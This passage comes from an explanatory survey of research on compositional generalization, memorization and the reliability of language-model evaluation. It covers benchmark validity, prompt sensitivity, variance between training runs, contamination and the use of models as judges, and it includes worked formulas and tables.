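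| British or American synonym | Natural | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Even the best models often translated a sentence differently because of an unrelated change elsewhere. More training data generally made them more consistent, although the scores for real phrases in templates hardly changed. Dankers and colleagues call the trend unfavourable because compositionality is supposed to let a learner manage with few examples.

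However, only some of the inconsistencies were mistakes. The authors examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the tests with replaced nouns and sentences, 40% of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the two translations, 38% were rephrasings, 16% came from ambiguity in the English and 6% were differences in formatting. In one such error, a model translated "donut" in "the king that eats the donut" as "ezel", which means donkey. Errors were more common among models with less training data, so part of the improvement in the table may come from better translation in general, without any change in how the models combine phrases.

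The idiom test checked for the opposite fault, translating too literally. The Dutch for "by heart" is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"), so a translation containing "hart" ("heart") is too literal. The team followed 20 idioms through training. At first the models produced only common Dutch words, then they translated the idioms literally, and finally they learned the idiomatic versions. Models in the artificial task had likewise applied the rule before they memorized the exceptions. But when the researchers surrounded an idiom with ten random words, the models returned to a literal translation in nearly every case. The same models thus took too much context into account in ordinary sentences and too little with idioms.

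The researchers had planned to measure translation quality on two existing test sets, but found nearly all of both in their training data and switched to a newer one.

### German plurals

German nouns raise the same problem of rules and exceptions within single words. German has several plural endings that speakers extend to new words, but none covers a majority of nouns, so a learner can't treat one ending as the rule and the rest as exceptions. According to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022), earlier work had concluded that networks simply extend the most frequent patterns to unfamiliar words.

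In *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes* (2021), Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues examined how an LSTM forms German plurals. They combined behavioural tests with diagnostic classifiers and interventions, which brings this paper closer to Hupkes's interpretability research than Dankers's other work. Their results suggest that the network relies on noun features that also matter in rule-based accounts of German. But the network also learned shortcuts, and Dankers and colleagues consider overcoming these crucial for more human-like generalization.

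### What does a translation model memorize?

A model has to memorize idioms because it can't derive them from rules. Dankers studied idioms in translation with Christopher Lucas and Ivan Titov in a 2022 paper without Hupkes, then studied memorization more broadly with Titov and Hupkes. Hupkes had already co-written a 2021 paper on memorization in transformers with Eugene Kharitonov and Marco Baroni. Dankers did part of the work with Titov and Hupkes during an internship at FAIR, which is better evidence of a working relationship there than co-authorship alone.

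Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, used a measure called counterfactual memorization, which came from research on image recognition. It compares how well models do on an example when it is in their training data with how well they do when it isn't. For a source sentence *x* and its translation *y*:

CM(*x*, *y*) = average score of models trained with (*x*, *y*) − average score of models trained without it

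The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to each successive word of the translation, so long sentences don't score badly just for being long. If a translation has two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Retraining a model for every left-out sentence would be far too expensive. The team instead trained 40 models, each on a random half of the data, so that about 20 had seen any given example and about 20 had not. Three of their English–Dutch examples show what the measure picks up:

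| Dutch translation | Trained with it | Trained without it | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out "our little adventure" | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Nearly word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Has "life" instead of "lie" | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Models could not predict that a translator would leave out the adventure, but they could learn it from the example. No rule would produce the mistranslation either, yet it has the lowest value because the models did badly on it even after training on it. A low value can therefore mean that an example is either easy or too hard to memorize. To separate these cases, the authors plotted both scores on a map of five million examples, a million each for translation from English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian.

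Examples with rare words, long sentences or words that the system splits into many pieces tended to be memorized more. A small network trained on the German examples predicted the scores in the other languages from such features, with correlations of around 0.7. The patterns therefore don't seem specific to one language, though all five languages are European, some are closely related to English, and all have plenty of data.

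The team then removed examples from different regions of the English–Dutch map and trained new models on the rest. Removing examples with high counterfactual memorization generally did the most harm, possibly because unusual examples help a model with other unusual sentences. The researchers also inserted a stray word into sentences, which sometimes made the translation lose almost all connection with the original. They counted these cases as hallucinations. But among sentences the model had trained on, those that led to hallucinations tended to have high memorization scores. Dankers and colleagues conclude that memorization is not simply good or bad.

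The exact scores depend on the models and the amount of data, and a larger model would probably memorize more. The interest in when models follow rules and when they store exceptions carries over from *Compositionality decomposed*. In 2019 the researchers planted the exceptions themselves, whereas here they measured how much memorization each example in a real corpus required. The measure is based only on a model's output, and the authors recommended that future work examine where in a model's parameters memorization happens, which would bring the subject back to interpretability.

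### Weber: one model, many grammatical tasks

A language model is trained on a single task, predicting words, but to do it well the model has to learn word order, agreement and much else at the same time. In *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) proposed treating these as separate tasks and studying whether learning one helps with another. They tested this on negative polarity items such as "any", which Jumelet and Hupkes had already studied. Nine types of context permit these items, and a model could learn each type separately or learn what they have in common.

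The team trained LSTMs on English Wikipedia and tested them every 100 batches. For each type of context, they counted how many examples the model had seen by the time it reached 95% of its final accuracy. The rarer the context, the fewer examples the model needed (r = 0.89), as one would expect if it reused what it had learned from common contexts. But this result alone is weak evidence of reuse. If accuracy on all nine types rose at the same time because the model was getting better at English, it would also have seen fewer examples of the rare types by that point.

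Weber and colleagues ran a second experiment to address this problem. They made nine versions of the training text, each of which kept polarity items in only one type of context and replaced the sentences with polarity items in other contexts with neutral sentences of the same length. For seven of the nine types, a model trained on the full text learned faster and ended up more accurate than a model trained on the version with only that type. Rarer types again benefited more (r = 0.76), although nine types are few for a correlation. This experiment is much better evidence of transfer between related constructions than the first.

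In 2024 the same four authors extended the idea from one construction to a large part of English grammar, with Bruni and Hupkes as joint senior authors. Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, used BLiMP, a test set with 67 grammatical tasks that belong to 13 broader phenomena. Each task has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The procedure has three steps:

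1. Test a trained language model on all 67 tasks.
2. Make a separate copy for each task and train it a little further on that task alone.
3. Test every copy on all 67 tasks again.

The changes in accuracy form a table that the authors call a task space. They divide each gain by the largest possible gain, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 0.5. If training on one task improves another, the model presumably treats them as related. If it worsens the other, the tasks share mechanisms but conflict, and if nothing changes, the model handles them separately. The authors call this "similarity probing", but they train no classifier on the activations, so the objection that a probe may find information the model never uses doesn't apply in the same way.

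The difficulty lies in training on one task alone, since almost any English sentence also teaches subject–verb agreement. The researchers solved this with the sentence pairs. "John did not see anything" and "John did see anything" differ only in what permits "anything". Training normally adjusts a model's parameters according to a gradient *g*, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The researchers computed one gradient for the grammatical sentence and one for the ungrammatical sentence, and subtracted:

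*g*<sup>Δ</sup> = *g*<sup>+</sup> − *g*<sup>−</sup>

Whatever the two sentences share should largely cancel out. The researchers then updated only the parameters where the difference exceeded 0.001, about 5% of the total on average. This improved the chosen task at least as much as ordinary training did, while damaging the model's general ability to predict text far less.

They applied the method to transformers with 27, 70 and 203 million parameters, and found that larger models generalized more within a phenomenon. The averages for individual phenomena are more mixed:

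| Transfer between tasks within a phenomenon | 27 million | 70 million | 203 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these dogs") | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Negative polarity items | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Binding (what "himself" can refer to) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Irregular forms | −0.42 | −0.62 | −0.97 |

Increasing model size greatly improved performance on agreement but did not improve it on binding or on polarity items, the subject of the 2021 paper. The largest model did worst on irregular forms because learning one use of these forms almost completely undid its learning of another.

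The overall pattern of transfer appeared within the first few passes through the training text and then grew stronger, without the distinct stages of human learning. Weber and colleagues suggest this may reflect the weak systematic generalization reported in *Compositionality decomposed* and similar studies, but they did not test the explanation. They also trained and tested each task on sentences from the same templates, so a copy may have learned quirks of the templates along with the grammar. The largest of the three models is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the trend with size continues in larger models.

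## How did collaborations with Sun, Weber and Meta colleagues shape the evaluation of language models?

By 2023 researchers had built many tests of compositional generalization besides the five in *Compositionality decomposed*, but few had checked whether they measured the same ability. Social scientists routinely check a test's validity by comparing it with other tests of the same thing. Hupkes and Sun tried this with language models. Hupkes's later work at Meta has mostly examined how far test scores can be trusted.

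### Do tests of the same ability agree?

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) used four datasets in which a model turns English into a formal expression. In SCAN, for example, "turn left after jump twice" becomes the actions jump, jump, turn left. Programs generated SCAN and COGS from rules, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider. Researchers can divide each dataset into training and test data in several ways, called splits. A length split, for instance, trains on short examples and tests on long ones. The team used 18 splits, including a few ordinary ones for comparison, and ran six kinds of model on each: two LSTMs, a transformer, the pretrained transformers T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, a model designed for compositionality.

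They then compared how any two splits ranked the models, using a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The length splits of the two human-written datasets show how it works (scores are percentages of correct outputs):

| Length split | T5 | BART | Transformer | Neural-BTG | One-directional LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
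|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 41.1 | 36.1 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Spider | 35.4 | 7.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 14.0 |

Six models make 15 pairs. Nine pairs are in the same order on both datasets, five are reversed and one is tied on Spider, so τ is (9 − 5)/15, or about 0.27. The published value is 0.23, probably because it treats repeated training runs differently. T5 ranks first on both datasets, but BART ranks second on GeoQuery and last on Spider, so testing on only one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about BART on the other.

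Agreement averaged 0.22 across all 153 pairs of splits, and only ten pairs reached 0.7. A perfect 1 was not realistic, because the models' ranking changed somewhat even on the same split when the team retrained them with new random seeds. Agreement between these repeats averaged 0.76.

Different definitions of compositionality do not seem to be the main reason the splits disagree. Splits of the same dataset with different definitions agreed at 0.38 on average, slightly more than the 0.32 for splits of different datasets with the same definition. If the definition determined what a split measured, sharing a definition should have raised agreement much more than sharing a dataset. On the length splits alone, agreement between datasets averaged 0.16.

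Each dataset has its own vocabulary, sentence patterns and output format, and a model can handle these well or badly regardless of its compositional ability. Sun and colleagues tested one such influence by replacing some of the words with meaningless strings. Accuracy dropped sharply for the pretrained models but not for the others, so some of the pretrained models' advantage came from having seen the words before. Many of the highest agreements were also between an ordinary split and a compositional one, which suggests that measuring compositionality separately from general competence is harder than the names of the splits imply.

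The two human-written datasets agreed better (0.54) than the synthetic ones (0.22). Human authorship may not be the cause, since both human-written datasets are about querying databases and the same earlier researchers made their compositional splits. The comparison also used few models. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, a later analysis of more than 40 benchmarks, found that overlooked choices of method can change the results of such comparisons considerably. The exact figures from 2023 therefore deserve less weight than the general finding that two tests with the same name can rank models very differently.

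### Changing the prompt

Weber's work with Hupkes examined a different source of unreliable scores. Researchers were increasingly testing models through in-context learning, where the prompt contains an instruction and a few solved examples and the model's parameters stay fixed. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) first checked whether prompted models pick up misleading patterns from those examples, and found that they do this much less than models trained on a specific task, which often pick up such patterns.

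The second, larger experiment used LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, and Alpaca versions of them trained further to follow instructions. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The team varied ten factors in 1,536 combinations and ran each on the same 600 questions. Some factors should help, such as giving five solved examples instead of two, while others should make no difference, such as rewording an instruction without changing its meaning.

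Large models scored from below chance to 67%, depending on the set-up. The instruction that introduced the question mattered most. Giving more examples or balancing their answers made only small but fairly dependable differences across set-ups. Calibration, a correction for a model's bias towards certain answers, lowered accuracy for all but the smallest model. Its effect depended heavily on the other factors, so it might help with one instruction and hurt with another. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were more consistent.

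The instruction effect was large partly because Weber and colleagues had tried 15 instructions in advance and picked the two best and the two worst for the comparison. More surprisingly, some instructions in that first trial gave similarly high accuracy but led the models to quite different answers. This means the models were getting different questions right, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

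Researchers could present such tests at the GenBench workshops, held in 2023 and 2024 at EMNLP, a large NLP conference. Hupkes and Dankers were among the organizers of the first workshop. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes contributed a consistency test to it, with 96 set-ups that other researchers could run on their own models.

Models newer than LLaMA still answer inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four related questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every question in a family correctly on repeated tries. The questions were chosen from those that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions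 in general. The study also measured something slightly different from Weber's team, who kept the question the same and changed the prompt around it. Kelly and colleagues based their measure on 2024 work by Shunyu Yao and others, so the resemblance to Weber's study isn't evidence of influence.

Prompt wording also remains a practical problem. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests the originality of models' descriptions of alien creatures, tried five rewordings of its prompt. It advises against comparing scores or rankings obtained with different wordings.

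### Llama 3 and the variance between training runs

Hupkes led the evaluation of pretrained models for Llama 3, the family of language models that Meta released for download in 2024. Developers use benchmark scores during pretraining to make choices, such as which of two mixtures of training data to use, and a one-point difference may determine which they choose. They therefore need to know how large a difference can arise by chance.

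Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets its initial parameters. They saved each model at 21 points during training and tested it on 13 benchmarks. The table gives some of the results. The spread is the standard deviation between the ten runs, averaged over training.

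| Benchmark | Questions | Final score | Spread between runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | ±8.30 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | ±3.98 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | ±0.93 |
| MMLU (exam questions), standard | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | ±0.72 |
| MMLU, answers written out | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | ±0.79 |

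The last column comes from a different kind of chance, the choice of questions. For a score *S* (as a fraction) on *N* questions, the interval is approximately

±1.96 · √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*N*)

With *S* = 0.788 and *N* = 100, this gives ±0.080, or 8 points. (The table's 8.30 is an average over all stages of training.) The spread between runs is smaller because every run uses the same questions, and it is the better guide for comparing two data mixtures. But measuring it requires several expensive training runs, while calculating the interval requires only one. The measured spread may also be too low, because shuffling the training data would add another source of random variation.

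The two MMLU rows differ only in format. In the standard version, the model picks a letter from A to D. In the cloze version, the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each answer. After 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, the models still scored near 25% on the standard version, as expected from guessing, but well above that on cloze. A larger model suddenly improved on the standard version at around 800 billion tokens. The early models had apparently learned some of the answers but couldn't yet handle the letter format. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze version for comparing models early in training. It would be a poor choice for reporting a finished model's ability, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on the standard version and 60.6% on cloze.

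In the same paper, Madaan, Hupkes and colleagues also found limits in tinyBenchmarks, a method Weber had helped Felipe Maia Polo and others develop. It estimates a model's score on a large benchmark from only 100 well-chosen questions, using ideas from item response theory, a set of statistical models for human exams. The estimates of average scores were fairly good. On HellaSwag, the better version gave 68.8 instead of 70.1. But the spread between runs rose from 0.21 to 2.42, and in a comparison of 70 models, up to 12% of all pairs were ranked in the opposite order from the full benchmark. A small test can therefore be good enough for a rough estimate of one model's score but unsuitable for choosing between two similar models.

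Weber also worked with Polo and others on PromptEval (2024), which estimates how a model's scores vary across many prompts without running every question with every prompt. On MMLU, it could estimate the range of scores across 100 prompts with about as much computation as running two. PromptEval comes closer to solving the problem from *Mind the instructions* because evaluators can report a range of scores instead of a single score that may be unusually high or low because of the prompt's wording.

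### How much does contamination raise scores?

Hupkes had already warned about contamination, and at Meta she had access to the training data, so she could study how contamination affects scores. Deciding what counts as contamination is difficult because a test question may appear in the training text in full or in part, or may share only a stock phrase with thousands of documents.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, judged definitions of contamination by their consequences. Their best general method works as follows:

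1. For each test question, find the longest run of at least eight tokens that also occurs in the training text.
2. Divide its length by the length of the question, which gives a contamination score between 0 and 1.
3. Choose a threshold, and call every question below it clean.
4. Subtract the model's score on the clean questions from its score on the whole benchmark.

The estimated performance gain is a model's overall score minus its score on the clean questions, so a model that scores 60% overall and 50% on the clean questions has a gain of 10 points. The team applied four such methods to 13 benchmarks and seven models from two families, Llama 1 and Pythia. For the largest Llama 1 model, they estimated gains of 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The gains for the Pythia models were mostly between 2 and 8 points. Larger models generally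 benefited more from the same amount of contamination, as long as they had room to improve.

These gains may not be due entirely to contamination, since the contaminated questions may be easier than the clean ones, for example because they concern well-known facts. Dankers's counterfactual measure of memorization avoided this problem, but it requires training many models, which would take far too much computation here. Singh and colleagues also chose the threshold that made the gain most statistically significant, which tends to favour large estimates. On two benchmarks, up to about half of the questions overlapped with the training text without any measurable gain. The study gives good reason to distrust a claim that contamination is negligible, but an estimated gain of 25 points doesn't mean that the model would lose 25 points without the contamination.

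Meta's technical report on Llama 3 is the clearest case of a developer using this research. It follows Madaan and colleagues in reporting confidence intervals, and its contamination analysis largely follows Singh and colleagues, whose paper came out a few months later. However, this adoption was not independent of Hupkes, who worked at Meta and led part of the Llama 3 team's work.

Hupkes also worked with Nicholas Roberts and others at Meta on how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2025 they found that the best division depends on the skill, since answering factual questions benefits more from extra parameters and writing code benefits more from extra data. The choice of test can therefore affect how large a model a developer builds.

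### Can a model mark another model's answers?

Marking free-form answers by hand is slow, so researchers often let a language model do it. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) chose a task on which people hardly ever disagree, so that any disagreement would be the judge's error. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 judges marked the answers as correct or incorrect against a list of accepted ones. Eleven of the judges were language models, and the other two were simple rules. One rule accepts only exact matches to a listed answer, and the other, called "contains", accepts any response that includes a listed answer.

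The obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which judge and human agree, but it can mislead badly. Suppose that a human accepts 90 of 100 answers and a judge marks everything correct without reading it. They agree on 90 answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The human marks 90% of answers correct and the judge marks all of them correct, so they agree on 90% of answers. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0, meaning the judge agrees with the human no more often than chance would predict.

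Thakur and colleagues used Scott's π, a similar measure, because kappa has known theoretical problems. Scott's π calculates chance agreement from the two markers' average rate of saying "correct", here 95%. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and π is about −0.05.

Individual humans reached a π of 0.96 with the majority verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best judge, Llama 3 70B, reached 0.88, and only Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo came close. Some judges that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers still gave models total scores more than 10 points off. Judges with a π above 0.8 were off by at most about 5 points.

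A poor judge could still rank the models well. The "contains" rule had a π of only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. If a judge is equally too strict with every model, their order stays the same. But the models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, and such large differences in ability make ranking easier. A simple rule may do much worse with nearly equal models, which are the ones developers most need help ranking.

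These judges are all old now, and newer models probably grade trivia answers better. But the same calculation of chance agreement still applies to any judge that grades many more right answers than wrong ones.

### Questions that are local to a language

Many multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones. They can show whether a model understands a question in Bengali, but much of their content interests mainly English speakers. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) therefore had native speakers write 500 questions in each of 31 languages, based on popular Wikipedia pages about topics of local interest. They also had the questions translated into and out of English. Half of each set is a hidden test based on less visited pages, which guards against contamination and deliberately makes the test differ from the published half.

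None of the 11 models did well on the published half. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average, 34.4%, with almost 35 points between its best and worst languages. GPT-4o averaged 34.0%, but its gap was nearly 49 points. Most of the stronger models also answered questions about a place better in that place's language than in English, which suggests that a fact learned in one language is not always available in another.

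The largest such difference, 24 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may be due to the format of the answers. An answer counted only if it matched an accepted one word for word after some automatic tidying, and chat models often didn't follow the required format, especially in English. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 scored 2.5%, compared with 19.7% for its base version, which also looks more like a format problem than a loss of knowledge. Hupkes and Bogoychev cite Weber's study on the effect of prompts, but they didn't search for the best prompt in each language because there were so many.

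They also compared the local questions with questions translated from English. The models ranked the same on both, but individual scores differed by up to 22 points, and some languages looked much easier or harder. Translated tests may therefore be enough to show which model is best but mislead a developer who wants to know which languages need work.

### The collaborators' own work and its uptake

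Sun later did doctoral research at Johns Hopkins University. In *Amuro & Char* (2024), Sun and Mark Dredze fine-tuned checkpoints from many points in a model's pretraining and found improvements that became visible only after fine-tuning. As with the two versions of MMLU, testing only the pretrained model would have missed them.

Giulianelli has worked on graders and agents. In a 2025 paper, Anna Bavaresco, Giulianelli and others compared language models with human judges on 20 datasets. How closely the models matched people varied greatly between tasks, so the results on trivia in *Judging the Judges* may not hold for, say, judging the quality of a conversation. In *Skewed Score* (2025), Magda Dubois, Giulianelli and others proposed a statistical model that estimates a grader's biases at the same time as the abilities of the systems it grades.

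He also contributed to a 2025 checklist for agent benchmarks by Yuxuan Zhu and others. They found that one well-known benchmark counted empty responses as successes on some tasks, so an agent could earn points by doing nothing. This is a more basic validity failure than any in Sun's study, where the tests at least rewarded correct outputs.

Outside Meta, the visible uptake of the variance, contamination and judge studies is mainly citations, and no other large developer has publicly credited them as the basis of its evaluation procedure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring AI search engines, calls the study by Madaan and colleagues its closest methodological ally but describes it loosely. It attributes the variation in that study only to a model's random choice of words, when the central experiment compared ten separately trained models.
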